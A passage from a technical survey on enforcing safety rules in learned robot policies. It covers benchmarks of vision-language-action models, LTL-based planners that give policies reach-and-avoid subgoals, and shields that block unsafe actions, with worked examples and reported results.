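Li and colleagues trained and tested on the same negated sentences, 13 in simulation and five on the real arm. This is the main weakness of their results, which show that a policy can learn particular prohibitions but not that it can follow a new one. NegaAlign also needs a permitted alternative that the robot already has a command for. "Keep off the wet floor" has no such alternative, because the robot must still go to the same shelf, only by a different route.

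### Safe because it did nothing

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiGuard*, measured how much of a robot's apparent safety comes from inaction. Their benchmark has 200 simulated household tasks, each with a safety rule in LTLf that the software checks at every step without stopping the robot, and they ran more than 23,000 rollouts. In the Jar tasks, for example, the robot must close a jar and then carry it, under the rule

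$$(\textit{on table}\ \mathsf{W}\ \textit{closed}) \wedge \mathsf{G}\,\textit{intact}.$$

The operator $\mathsf{W}$, or "weak until", works like $\mathsf{U}$ except that the second condition never has to come true. A robot that leaves the open jar on the table forever therefore obeys the rule.

Peng and colleagues fine-tuned four VLAs on demonstrations that finished the task without a violation. The standard instructions did not mention the rule. In the standard scenes, 6 to 21 percent of each policy's successful rollouts broke it. These percentages understate the problem, because most of the successes came from Clutter, a group of tasks in which no policy broke the rule in simulation. Without Clutter, the published counts give 12 violations in 59 successes for π0.5, the best of the four by this measure, and 12 in 13 for SmolVLA, a small open model. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) found the same gap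 between success and safety on other tasks. Among 15 tabletop policies with success rates above 90 percent, 18 to 28 percent of episodes were unsafe.

Before fine-tuning, the three policies that Peng and colleagues could test broke no rule in 78 to 83 percent of rollouts, but they completed at most 1.8 percent of tasks. In half to four-fifths of these apparently safe rollouts, the arm never touched a relevant object.

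To separate care from inaction, Peng and colleagues call a rollout *engaged* once any part of the arm touches an object that matters to the task, and they count violations only from then on. The overall violation rate then splits into two factors:

$$\Pr[\text{violation}] = \Pr[\text{engaged}] \times \Pr[\text{violation} \mid \text{engaged}].$$

| Policy | Engaged | Violation rate when engaged | Overall violation rate |
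|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, before fine-tuning | 41.3% | 54.0% | 22.3% |
| π0.5, after | 83.7% | 20.9% | 17.5% |
| π0, before | 56.3% | 29.6% | 16.7% |
| π0, after | 95.8% | 24.8% | 23.8% |
| SmolVLA, before | 33.0% | 51.2% | 16.8% |
| SmolVLA, after | 88.7% | 42.1% | 37.3% |

After fine-tuning, SmolVLA touched things far more often, so its overall violation rate more than doubled, even though it broke the rule less often once it had touched something.

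The violation rate among engaged rollouts is also flawed, because it depends on which tasks a policy engages with. Before fine-tuning, 42 percent of π0's engaged rollouts were in Clutter, where violations never happened. With Clutter excluded, π0's violation rate fell from 51 percent before fine-tuning to 35 percent after, a much larger improvement than the table shows. The share of rollouts that are both successful and safe avoids these problems, and it remained low after fine-tuning, ranging from 7.5 percent for SmolVLA to 29.8 percent for π0.5.

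Violation rates in simulation also poorly predicted those on the real robot. Across 12 matched comparisons, the correlation between simulation and a physical arm was 0.91 for success rates but 0.09 for violation rates. In Clutter scenes with a recoloured or relocated target, π0.5 committed violations in none of 30 simulated rollouts but in 17 of 30 on the physical arm.

### Does it help to state the rule in the prompt?

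Peng and colleagues also trained separate versions of three policies with the safety rule added to every instruction, either in plain English or as an LTLf formula. They tested each version with the same format it was trained on. The table gives the share of engaged rollouts without a violation.

| Tasks and policy | No rule | English | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jar, π0.5 | 61.0% | 73.5% | 69.2% |
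| Jar, GR00T | 51.4% | 64.0% | 56.6% |
| Jar, SmolVLA | 30.3% | 41.6% | 33.3% |
| Stack, π0.5 | 69.7% | 61.5% | 62.7% |
| Stack, GR00T | 38.3% | 31.3% | 40.5% |
| Stack, SmolVLA | 22.2% | 24.6% | 19.2% |

On Jar, both formats helped all three policies, and English helped more. On Stack, where the robot has to take an object out of a pile without toppling anything, neither format helped consistently. Each figure comes from roughly 60 to 80 engaged rollouts, so most of the differences on Stack could be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the Jar results, because all three policies improved.

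It is unclear why the two differ. Peng and colleagues suggest that stating a rule helps only with tasks within the policy's abilities, and they caution that Jar and Stack differ in more than length. Their counts don't fit this explanation well, because SmolVLA completed only one of 78 Jar rollouts without the rule and still improved by 11 points with it. Another possibility is that the Jar rule is mostly about the order of two actions, closing and then lifting, while "topple nothing" requires steady movement, which an instruction can't teach the policy.

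Even on Jar, stating the rule did not increase the number of tasks completed safely. For π0.5, safe completions fell from 21 of 78 rollouts to 19 with the English rule and 11 with the formula. The overall drop in violations came entirely from unfinished rollouts. Among finished rollouts, violations rose from 4 to 7 with the English rule and 8 with the formula. The experiment also can't show whether the policies would follow a new rule, because every training instruction within each version carried the same safety text. The training data therefore had no examples of a different rule requiring a different action.

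### The same road with the opposite instruction

A policy can also appear to obey an instruction because it would have behaved that way anyway, as when a car that never overtakes is told not to overtake. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests for this in driving by starting a VLA twice in the same scene with opposite instructions, such as passing the vehicle ahead or following it. Both instructions are safe and feasible, and the pair counts as a success only if the car carries out both.

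They ran six driving VLAs on 64 such pairs in the CARLA simulator, with three wordings of each. In 93.2 percent of the successful runs, the model failed the other run in the pair. No model completed more than 2 of its 192 paired tests, and LMDrive, which had the highest success rate on single instructions at 12.2 percent, completed none. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 also completed no pairs in scenes reconstructed from real roads, although it never crashed or left the road and scored 97 out of 100 for progress along the route.

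Most of these instructions are not prohibitions, so the benchmark measures language control in general. It also includes six exploratory cases in which the passenger's request conflicts with safety. The models sometimes refused correctly, but they never carried out a safe alternative in the 24 trials that called for one.

### Better training data or a check outside the model?

The NegaBench results support the view that policies fail on negated instructions because their training data lacks them. The policies had the necessary skills, and their success rate on negated instructions rose from 2.6 percent to over 88 percent once training included them. Srivastava and Aqlan conclude instead that a system built on a model like OpenVLA should enforce prohibitions outside the instruction.

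For avoidance constraints, the second view is more convincing. The repaired π0.5 still failed on more than a tenth of negated instructions, even though it had trained on those sentences. Small changes in wording can also greatly affect performance. When Peng and colleagues replaced "pick up" with "lift" and made similar substitutions, SmolVLA's safe successes in Clutter fell from 44 to 2 of 165 rollouts. More demonstrations of the same kind did not reliably make policies safer. On tasks with a cabinet drawer, π0.5 broke the rule in 30 to 42 percent of engaged rollouts, with no steady improvement as training increased from 8 to 40 demonstrations per task.

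There is also direct evidence that outside checks help. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) added a safety filter to several VLAs, and the share of safe episodes rose by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points across all eight combinations of policy and benchmark. The filter predicted the consequences of each action with an exact simulator, which no real robot has. Even so, only 63 percent of episodes were safe in one combination.

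An outside check can't replace the training, though. A filter that stops the robot from picking up the knife does not make it fetch the spoon, and somebody has to translate "not the knife" into a condition the filter can evaluate. It makes sense to train the policy on negated instructions so that it usually chooses a permitted action, and to rely on the check when it doesn't.

### What carries over to reinforcement learning

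The success and violation rates for these robot arms come from imitation-trained policies and are weak evidence about reward-trained ones. Safe demonstrations contain no violations, so a policy trained to imitate them gets no signal that violations are bad. Peng and colleagues suggest supplying this signal by turning the step-by-step safety verdicts into costs or rewards for further training. SafeVLA already uses reinforcement learning to train a VLA under safety constraints, according to *VLSA* (2025), which criticises such methods for having no explicit mechanism to enforce limits at runtime. The limitations of penalties and cost budgets described above also apply to these methods.

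The problem with "not" carries over to robot policies. If the reward never depends on a negation during training, a policy that ignores the word gets the same return as one that follows it. Developers would have to include negated instructions in training and reward the robot only when it obeys them.

Inaction may be a greater problem under reinforcement learning. The untuned VLAs in ManiGuard often failed to touch anything because they were not adapted to the tasks. A robot trained with rewards may stay put because doing so maximizes its expected reward, as with the delivery robot under a penalty of 20.

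## How does a planner keep a learned policy away from forbidden regions?

A VLA has to infer what "not the knife" means for its next movement. A planner can do much of this interpretation in advance. It stores the rule as an automaton, a small diagram of states and transitions, and gives the low-level policy one short task at a time, each with something to reach and something to avoid. Most experiments with such planners use policies trained by reinforcement learning.

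### Turning a rule into short tasks

Suppose the delivery robot has to fetch the cup, then go to the shelf, and never touch the wet patch. An engineer or a language model first has to write this as a formula:

$$\mathsf{F}(\textit{cup} \wedge \mathsf{F}\,\textit{shelf}) \wedge \mathsf{G}\,\neg\textit{wet}$$

The label "cup" is true when the robot picks up the cup, and "shelf" is true while the robot stands at the shelf. The two places are far apart, so the labels are never both true.

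Standard software translates the formula into a *Büchi automaton*. The automaton has a finite number of states, some of them accepting, and its transitions depend on which labels are true. An endless run satisfies the formula if the automaton visits an accepting state infinitely often. The automaton for this rule needs four states.

| State | Situation | Reach | Avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| $q_0$ | No cup yet | cup | wet |
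| $q_1$ | Cup picked up | shelf | wet |
| $q_2$ (accepting) | Delivery finished | any dry place | wet |
| $q_3$ | Robot has touched the water | nothing | nothing |

No transition leads out of $q_3$. The planner works as follows:

1. It searches the automaton for a path from the current state to a cycle that contains an accepting state. Here the path runs from $q_0$ through $q_1$ to $q_2$, where the automaton can stay forever.
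2. It takes the next transition on that path and reads off a pair $\sigma$. The first part is the label that triggers the transition. The second part is the set of labels that would take the automaton off every such path, which here contains only "wet".
3. The low-level policy $\pi(a \mid s, \sigma)$ acts with this pair as an input. At the start, $\sigma$ is (cup, {wet}).
4. After every step, the software checks which labels are true and updates the automaton. Once the robot has the cup, the state becomes $q_1$ and the pair becomes (shelf, {wet}).

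The avoid set can differ between stages. If the robot must keep out of an aisle only until it has the cup, the aisle is in the avoid set in $q_0$ but not in $q_1$.

The policy still chooses the path within each stage, so the plan keeps the robot dry only if the second half of the pair affects the policy's actions.

### Making the policy respect the avoid set

An early solution uses what the policy has learned about reaching regions to avoid the forbidden ones. Xu and Fekri (2024), in *Generalization of Compositional Tasks with Logical Specification via Implicit Planning*, train a value function $V(s, g)$ that estimates how well the policy could reach any region $g$ from state $s$. A high value for a forbidden region means the robot could easily end up there. When the value exceeds a threshold such as 0.9, the robot stops pursuing its goal and takes the action that makes the forbidden region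 hardest to reach.

This takes little computation, but it is crude. The value measures how easily the robot could drive into the water if it tried, so the alarm can also go off while the robot is driving safely past. If the shelf stands next to the puddle, the robot may never reach the shelf. The method also chooses the evasive action based only on the forbidden region with the highest value, so a robot between two puddles may back away from one into the other. Xu and Fekri evaluated the method by its returns, which don't measure how often it entered forbidden regions.

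Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025), in *One Subgoal at a Time*, instead train the policy under a constraint on the worst moment of a run. Their method, GenZ-LTL, uses a function $h(s)$ that is positive where the robot touches something in the avoid set and at most zero elsewhere. The safety value of a policy is the highest value of $h$ from the current state onwards:

$$V_h(s) = \max_t h(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s.$$

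In states where some policy can keep $V_h(s)$ at or below zero, training aims for the policy that reaches the target fastest while doing so. Where no policy can, for instance because the robot is already sliding into the puddle, training aims to minimize the violation. The idea comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method for calculating which states still allow a system to avoid failure. Unlike a cost budget, the condition applies to each state separately, and the Lagrange multiplier that enforces it is a learned function of the state.

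Training uses randomly chosen pairs, one after another, and never a complete formula. The policy can follow a formula of any length because it receives only the current pair. The number of possible pairs is still a problem. With ten labels, encoding a pair directly would take 1,034 bits. GenZ-LTL avoids this in environments where the robot has a separate distance reading for each kind of zone, by merging the readings into two: the distance to the nearest thing to reach and the distance to the nearest thing to avoid. The policy then needs no training on a particular combination of forbidden zones.

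Guo and colleagues tested GenZ-LTL on a small grid and on a simulated robot that drives between randomly placed coloured zones. The table shows averages over the four hardest formulas in each environment. None of the methods was trained on these formulas.

| Method | Success, grid | Violations, grid | Success, robot | Violations, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 24% | 20% | 12% | 17% |
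| GCRL-LTL | 65% | 11% | 70% | 9% |
| DeepLTL | 76% | 1% | 87% | 3% |
| RAD-embeddings | 82% | 7% | 70% | 0% |
| GenZ-LTL | 95% | 0% | 98% | 1% |

The other four methods are trained without an explicit safety constraint. RAD-embeddings still had slightly fewer violations than GenZ-LTL with the robot, but it left about 30 percent of the tasks unfinished. All the methods that Guo and colleagues compared in this test performed worse when the zones were larger or more numerous.

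GenZ-LTL also handles subgoals that turn out to be impossible. If the formula permits either of two shelves and the robot takes much longer than usual to reach the first, the planner switches to the second. The failed attempt does no harm as long as the robot stayed out of the avoid set. But because the planner chooses one subgoal at a time, it can choose one that makes a later subgoal impossible. For example, the robot may fetch the nearest cup from a room whose door locks behind it, and then be unable to reach the shelf.

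*Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) tests for this weakness in a version of the coloured-zone environment where all green zones vanish once the robot enters a purple one. On three tasks that require planning around this, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 49 to 65 percent of runs, while the paper's own method, StructLTL, succeeded in 92 to 94 percent. StructLTL's policy receives the whole sequence of upcoming pairs, and an attention mechanism lets later pairs influence how the policy approaches the current one.

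StructLTL also writes each half of a pair as a short logical formula. With four labels $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, the condition $a \wedge \neg c$ replaces a list of four permitted combinations. This matters in a simulated warehouse, where several labels can be true at once, such as when a robot carries both a crate and a vase in region B. On a task to deliver a crate to region B without putting it down on the way, StructLTL succeeded in 95 percent of runs and DeepLTL in 67 percent. GenZ-LTL succeeded in 6 percent, but it ran without its merged distance readings, which don't work in this environment.

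For safety, however, StructLTL relies on an ordinary penalty. The policy receives a reward of 1 for completing the sequence and -1 for doing something it should avoid. Leaving discounting aside, a route with a 90 percent chance of success and a 10 percent chance of a violation has an expected return of 0.8. A route that never causes a violation but runs out of time in a quarter of attempts has an expected return of 0.75, so the policy should learn to take the first route. Jackermeier and colleagues say StructLTL generally has lower violation rates than the other methods, but they plot these rates over training instead of listing them by task.

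Automaton Constrained Q-Learning (ACQL), the method that picks the most rewarding action among those it predicts to be safe, gets its safety rules from the automaton too. Manganaris and colleagues find all states from which no path leads to an accepting state and negate the conditions on the transitions into them. In the cup example, this gives "not wet" for every stage. ACQL handled a rule that expires halfway through the task in 97.5 percent of runs with a simulated quadcopter and 87.5 percent with a four-legged walker. With a simple point mass, the average was 60 percent with a standard deviation of 54.8 across five training runs, which means that three runs produced a policy that always succeeded and two produced one that never did. An engineer therefore has to test the particular network that will go on the robot, because the method's average can be very misleading.

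ACQL trains a new policy for each formula, so a new rule requires retraining. Manganaris and colleagues also used it to train a policy for a real robot arm, which had to visit three positions in a storage cabinet in order without entering the space occupied by the walls or the table. The policy succeeded in all 16 simulated runs. They then moved it to the real arm, using a cabinet that matched the simulation exactly. Sixteen successes out of 16 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 17 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

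### What the planner can guarantee

A planner guarantees that the whole run obeys the formula if every skill reaches its target without touching anything in its avoid set and the labels are correct. The proof uses the automaton to get from the skills to the whole task, but it provides no evidence about the skills themselves. The planner starts each skill only in suitable states, and the guarantee relies on the skill then reaching its target and avoiding what it should. When the pushing policy drove the quadruped out of the room in Jetti and colleagues' trials, the plan was correct but the skill had not met this condition.

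Small risks add up over subgoals just as they do over actions. If each of 20 subgoals independently has a 2 percent chance of a violation, the chance of at least one violation is $1 - 0.98^{20}$, or about 33 percent. To keep the total at 1 percent, each subgoal can have only a 0.05 percent chance of a violation. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a skill is this reliable takes about 6,000 test runs without a violation.

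The same effect appears in endless tasks, which Guo and colleagues tested in episodes ten times as long as those in training. In one task, the simulated robot had to keep visiting certain zones in turn while avoiding another. GenZ-LTL completed about 55 rounds per episode and broke the rule in 7 percent of episodes, compared with about 30 rounds and 39 percent for DeepLTL. If the risk is the same in every round, it is roughly 0.13 percent per round for GenZ-LTL and 1.6 percent for DeepLTL. A 1.6 percent risk might look acceptable in a test of a single round.

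### The contract in mathematical form

In *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024) formalize this contract as a theorem. They divide the environment into rooms and train a separate policy for each exit direction to leave by that exit without entering a bad state. The planner then decides which exit to take in each room.

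A skill's chance of success depends on where it starts. A robot that enters a room from the north may have a clear route to the east door, while a robot that enters from the south has to pass an obstacle. The planner therefore has to take into account the door through which the robot came in. If the robot enters room $u$ from room $v$, the planner's model assigns exit $d$ the probability

$$P(\text{exit by } d \mid v \to u) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim I(v \to u)}\left[\mathrm{val}_s(\pi_{u,d})\right],$$

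where $I(v \to u)$ is the distribution of states in which the robot arrives and $\mathrm{val}_s$ is the discounted probability that the policy succeeds from state $s$. Along a route the planner multiplies these numbers. Three rooms with values of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.98 give 0.84 for the whole route. Delgrange and colleagues prove that this small model gives exactly the same value as the full system, provided that the values for the rooms are correct.

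In practice nobody knows the exact values, because each policy is a neural network in a room with unknown dynamics. Delgrange and colleagues train a simplified model of the room together with each policy. They then prove a limit on the difference between the policy's true value $V$ and the value $\hat V$ calculated from the simplified model:

$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{L}{\xi\,(1-\gamma)}.$$

$L$ is the average mismatch between the model's predictions and what happens next, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $1/\xi$ is the average length of an episode. Both can be estimated from simulated runs, to any desired level of confidence.

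The bound is far too loose to be useful in the experiment. The discount was 0.99 and the measured mismatch was between 0.48 and 0.78 for the four exit directions, so the right-hand side is at least 48, while the values lie between 0 and 1. To guarantee an error below 0.1 with episodes of 100 steps, the mismatch would have to be at most 0.00001.

Combining the rooms adds another difficulty, because training in each room starts from states the engineer chooses, but in use the robot arrives wherever the previous skill left it. The theorem for the whole system requires the training states to cover the states in which the robot can arrive. It also multiplies the error by a factor that depends on how much the two distributions of entry states differ. In one version, this factor is the largest ratio between the two probabilities of any entry state, raised to the power of the number of states. If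 the robot arrives in one state twice as often as in training, the factor for a room model with only 100 states is about $10^{30}$.

The experiments took place in a simulated grid with moving adversaries. The agent lost a life whenever it touched an adversary or ran out of time, and it failed once it had no lives left.

| Rooms | Lives | Adversaries | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 11 | 55% |
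| 9 | 3 | 11 | 70% |
| 25 | 3 | 23 | 49% |
| 25 | 5 | 23 | 57% |
| 49 | 7 | 47 | 3% |

Only the first row measures something close to an avoidance constraint, because in the others the agent could touch an adversary and continue. All rows use the same four policies, trained on the nine-room grid. They were good enough to make the planner useful, since a single policy trained on the whole nine-room task did not learn to reach the target. But they failed almost completely in the largest grid, despite the extra lives. The planner's predictions were also too high. For nine rooms and three lives, its model gave a discounted value of 0.43, but the measured value was 0.01.

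### Choosing skills by their estimated safety

If skills differ in reliability, the planner should prefer the safer ones. *Probabilistic logic shields* do this for single actions. An engineer writes safety rules as a short logic program. One rule might be that a move is unsafe if the next cell contains a pedestrian. The program combines these rules with sensor readings, which can be uncertain, to calculate the probability $P(\text{safe} \mid s, a)$ that an action is safe. If wet cells are unsafe and a camera gives a 30 percent chance that the next cell is wet, moving there is safe with probability 0.7. The shield then multiplies the policy's probability for each action by the probability that the action is safe, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

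Such a shield usually looks only one step ahead. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, extend it to whole skills. The safety of a skill $o$ is the probability that all its steps are safe, which they calculate recursively:

$$P(\text{safe} \mid s, o) = \mathbb{E}\Big[P(\text{safe} \mid s, a)\,\big(\beta(s') + (1 - \beta(s'))\,P(\text{safe} \mid s', o)\big)\Big].$$

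Here $a$ is the skill's next action, $s'$ is the state that follows, and $\beta(s')$ is the probability that the skill stops there. Only the current step counts if the skill stops, but if it continues, the safety of the current step is multiplied by the safety of the remaining steps. A skill whose three steps have safeties of 1, 0.9 and 0.8 therefore has a safety of 0.72.

Calculating the expectation directly would require a model of the environment, so Ascari and colleagues train a network, called a safety critic, to estimate it from observed steps. After each step, they move the estimate for the current state towards the product of that step's safety and the estimate for what follows. The result doesn't depend on how the planner chooses among skills, so they can train the critic beforehand or while the planner is learning.

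The planner's probability $\Pi(o \mid s)$ of choosing each skill then changes in the same way as for single actions:

$$\Pi^+(o \mid s) = \frac{P(\text{safe} \mid s, o)\,\Pi(o \mid s)}{\sum_{o'} P(\text{safe} \mid s, o')\,\Pi(o' \mid s)}.$$

Suppose the delivery robot's planner chooses the direct route, which has a safety of 0.05, with probability 0.8, and the detour, which has a safety of 1, with probability 0.2. After reweighting, it chooses the direct route with probability $0.04/0.24$, or about 17 percent, and the chance of a violation falls from 76 to 16 percent. But the planner can still choose a route that will almost certainly get the robot wet. If both routes had a safety of 0.05, reweighting would change nothing, because only the ratio between the safeties matters. A rule that must never be broken also needs a safety cutoff below which the planner may not choose a skill.

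The tests used a simulated city on a grid, where each skill drives to the next intersection in one of four directions. On the larger map, the agent had to avoid a military zone and, during school hours, pedestrians on the shortest route. With a critic that learned alongside the planner, the method had 87 percent fewer violations than a planner without a safety mechanism and 83 percent fewer than one trained with a Lagrangian penalty. With a critic trained beforehand, it had almost none. These figures count violations during training, so they don't give the finished planner's violation rate.

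Tests on a smaller map show why looking further ahead matters. The agent repeats its previous move with a probability of 0.3, whatever it chooses. A shield that only checks neighbouring cells reacts when the pedestrian is directly in front of the car, and by then even a stop command fails 30 percent of the time. Shielding whole skills reduced violations by 75 percent compared with this one-step shield, or by 98 percent with a critic trained beforehand. All these tests used correct safety rules and noise-free sensors, which made the critic's task much easier than it would be on a real robot.

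### One planner, two walking controllers

Another option is to ask less of the skill. Borquez, Peng and Bansal (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems*, built a planner for a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, that does not assume that the walking controller avoids obstacles. It only assumes that the robot follows velocity commands to within a fixed error. The planner treats the robot as a point with a position $(x, y)$, a heading $\varphi$ and a forward speed $V$:

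$$\dot x = k V \sin\varphi + d_x, \qquad \dot y = k V \cos\varphi + d_y, \qquad \|(d_x, d_y)\| \le 0.5 \text{ m/s}.$$

The factor $k$ depends on the gait. The disturbance $(d_x, d_y)$ covers everything the simple model leaves out, including slippery ground and the difference between the motion the planner commands and the motion the walking controller produces.

For every combination of position, heading, speed and gait on a grid, the software calculates whether the robot can still reach the goal without hitting an obstacle, even if the disturbance always pushes in the worst direction. This took about seven hours on a laptop processor for 980,000 grid points. On the robot, the planner only looks up the best turning rate, forward force and gait in the stored results, which takes about a millisecond. The model has to be very simple, because adding one state variable with 40 grid points would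 increase the computing time about fortyfold, to more than 11 days.

Borquez and colleagues ran this planner on top of two walking controllers on the real robot. One controller was trained by reinforcement learning, and the other used model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly optimises the robot's movements over a short horizon. The course included poles to weave through, a slope, a low overhang and a slippery section. Neither controller needed information about forbidden regions, so the engineers could swap one for the other without changing the rule.

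The safety figures come from simulation with a learned walking controller, with 100 runs for each planner and disturbance level. Without added disturbances, all of the new planner's runs that reached the goal were collision-free, and two MPC-based planners did about as well. With disturbances of 0.4 m/s, 81 percent of the new planner's runs that reached the goal were collision-free, compared with 48 and 44 percent for the MPC-based planners.

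The remaining 19 percent may still be consistent with the guarantee, even though 0.4 m/s is below the 0.5 m/s limit. The walking controller's own error counts toward that limit, so the 0.4 m/s and this error together may have exceeded it. The grid also only approximates the exact solution.

Borquez and colleagues estimated the disturbance limit of 0.5 m/s empirically. For a learned walking policy, such an estimate covers only the measured conditions, and a stumble on an unfamiliar surface could exceed it. A higher limit would cover more of these cases but leave fewer states from which the planner can guarantee success. If the limit exceeded the robot's top speed, the planner would have to assume that a disturbance could push the robot into a nearby obstacle whatever the robot did.

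## How does a shield block unsafe actions?

A planner leaves the movements between subgoals to the policy. A shield checks each action the policy chooses during these movements and allows it only if the robot could still obey the safety rule afterwards. Most shields look this up in a table computed beforehand from a model of the environment. The main experiments so far use policies trained by reinforcement learning, mostly in small simulated worlds with a few discrete actions.

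### Safety as a game

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* builds a shield from a safety rule and an abstract model of the environment. Software translates the rule from LTL into an automaton, much as the planners do. The model must include everything the environment might do that matters for the rule, but it can leave out the rest. For the delivery robot, the model needs the robot's position and speed but not the contents of the box.

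Together they define a game between the robot and its environment. In each round the robot picks an action, and the environment picks what happens next from the possibilities in the model. The robot loses if the run ever breaks the rule. A state is *winning* if the robot has a strategy that never loses from there, whatever the environment does. The software finds the winning states by elimination:

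1. It removes every state in which the robot has already broken the rule.
2. It removes every state in which each available action could lead to a removed state.
3. It repeats the second step until nothing changes.

The states that remain form the winning region $W$, and the shield's table follows directly:

$$\text{allowed}(s) = \{a : \text{every possible next state after } a \text{ lies in } W\}.$$

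The paper proves that this shield also interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if some environment that fits the model could then cause a violation.

The method also handles rules that involve timing. In one example from the paper, a 100-litre water tank must never overflow or run dry, and its valve must stay in each setting for at least three seconds. An open valve lets in up to two litres per second, so the shield stops the controller from opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres. If the valve opened at 94 litres, the tank could be full before the valve was allowed to close. The game has 602 states, and solving it took less than a second.

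The proof covers only environments that fit the model. If the real environment does something the model rules out, the construction counts the game as won, and from then on the shield allows every action. An engineer would have to add a fallback for this case, such as braking.

### Braking in time

Suppose the delivery robot has 5 free cells between it and the wet patch and is moving at speed 2. In each step it can change its speed by at most 1, and it then moves that many cells. It has three options:

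| New speed | Free cells left after the move | Speeds if it then brakes as hard as it can | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | Stops 4 cells before the water |
| 2 | 3 | 1, 0 | Stops 2 cells before the water |
| 3 | 2 | 2, 1 | Enters the water |

The shield blocks the robot from speeding up to 3 because the robot could not then stop before the water. A check that looks only one step ahead would allow the move, which ends 2 cells short of the water. But the robot can then slow down only to 2, which uses up both remaining cells, and its next move, at speed 1, takes it into the water.

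A robot that chooses a new speed $v$ and then brakes as hard as it can travels $v$ cells, then $v-1$, and so on down to 1. The shield can allow $v$ only if the number of free cells is at least

$$v + (v-1) + \dots + 1 = \frac{v(v+1)}{2}.$$

Speed 2 needs 3 cells and speed 3 needs 6, one more than the robot has.

The elimination procedure gives the same answer without a formula. In state $(d, v)$, the robot has $d$ free cells and is moving at speed $v$, with a top speed of 3. The first pass removes $(0,2)$, $(0,3)$ and $(1,3)$, because even the hardest braking puts the robot in the water on the next move. The second pass removes $(2,3)$, because the hardest braking there leads to $(0,2)$. The third pass removes nothing. Speeding up from $(5,2)$ leads to $(2,3)$, which is no longer in the table of winning states.

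So far, the robot's current state and action have fully determined its next state. Suppose instead that the floor is slippery, and the robot may slide one cell further each time it moves. Braking from speed $v$ takes $v$ moves, so the shield must allow for $v$ extra cells. Speed 2 now needs 5 cells instead of 3, and the shield only just allows it.

### Before the policy or after it?

A preemptive shield restricts the learner to a list of allowed actions, which in effect gives it a different MDP with fewer actions in some states. An algorithm that converges in ordinary MDPs therefore also converges with the shield, provided it receives the shield's internal state along with the robot's. In the water tank, for example, the allowed actions depend on how long ago the valve last moved. Without that information, the learner could close the valve at a given water level on some occasions but not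 others, and couldn't tell why.

A post-posed shield corrects the action after the policy has chosen it. This works even with a finished policy that has no information about the shield, so it is the more natural placement for a policy trained by imitation. If the policy is still learning, the shield must choose replacements by a fixed rule or from a fixed random distribution for learning to converge. Suppose the shield replaced speed 3 with speed 1 early in training and with speed 2 later on. Choosing speed 3 in the same state would then have different consequences at different times, so the learner's environment would no longer be an MDP.

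The training algorithm has to record a reward for each action the shield blocks. If it records a penalty, the policy learns to avoid the action, though without any guarantee. If it records the reward that the replacement earned, training doesn't discourage the policy from proposing the unsafe action, because doing so earns the same reward as proposing the replacement. In both cases the shield has to stay on after training.

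*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* also lets the policy submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield picks the first safe one. In a 15-by-9 grid with a moving obstacle, only one of the four shielded versions found the optimal path. Its policy ranked three actions at a time and received no penalty for blocked ones. In a simulated driving task, the shielded car never crashed and learned faster than a car without a shield, which was still crashing at the end of training.

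Pranger and Könighofer (2026) point out in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that a preemptive shield needs a learning algorithm that can accept a list of forbidden actions. A post-posed shield works with any algorithm, but its corrections can bias what the policy learns.

### Allowing a small risk

Where an absolute guarantee would block too much, a probabilistic shield allows actions with a small risk. Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of an action $a$ in state $s$ as

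$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; p_{\min}(s'),$$

where $p_{\min}(s')$ is the lowest probability of a violation from $s'$ onwards that any policy could achieve. The shield allows the action if its risk is at most a threshold $\delta$. If every action exceeds the threshold, a preemptive shield allows only the least risky ones. For a post-posed shield, the engineer chooses the replacement, which can be a fixed action such as braking, the safest action, or the safe action that the policy rates highest.

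Pranger and Könighofer tested such shields in MiniGridSafe, a set of grid worlds they built by adding slippery tiles and moving opponents to an existing library. In the first test, an agent crosses slippery tiles next to lava. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and -1 for falling into the lava, and the tiles push it north or south with a probability of 0.1. They trained agents with shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, and others without a shield, with five runs each. The shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and fell into the lava only a few times. The unshielded agents eventually earned reasonable rewards too, but fell in throughout training.

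In the second test, the agent has to reach a goal without being caught by an opponent on patrol. The shield had a threshold of 0 and allowed for any move by the opponent, which actually followed a fixed route. The shielded agents quickly learned to reach the goal while avoiding the opponent, whereas the unshielded agents never learned to avoid it and their rewards stayed low. The shield improved performance as well as safety because the agents did not have to learn by trial and error how to avoid capture.

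These conditions are close to the best a shield could have. The software generates the shield's model from the environment itself, so the two match exactly, whereas a robot's model never matches its surroundings that closely. Pranger and Könighofer also compared the shield only with ordinary training, not with methods that use a cost budget.

### From one action to a whole run

The threshold $\delta$ does not limit the risk of a whole run, because $p_{\min}$ is calculated as if the robot will behave as safely as possible from the next state on. Suppose the delivery robot's route has three corners near water. Cutting a corner carries a 4 percent chance of slipping in, and going wide carries none. With $\delta = 0.05$, the shield lets the robot cut the first corner because it calculates the risk as if the robot will go wide at the other two. It calculates the same 4 percent risk at the second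 and third corners, so it allows those cuts too. A robot that cuts all three corners has an 11.5 percent chance of slipping in over the whole run.

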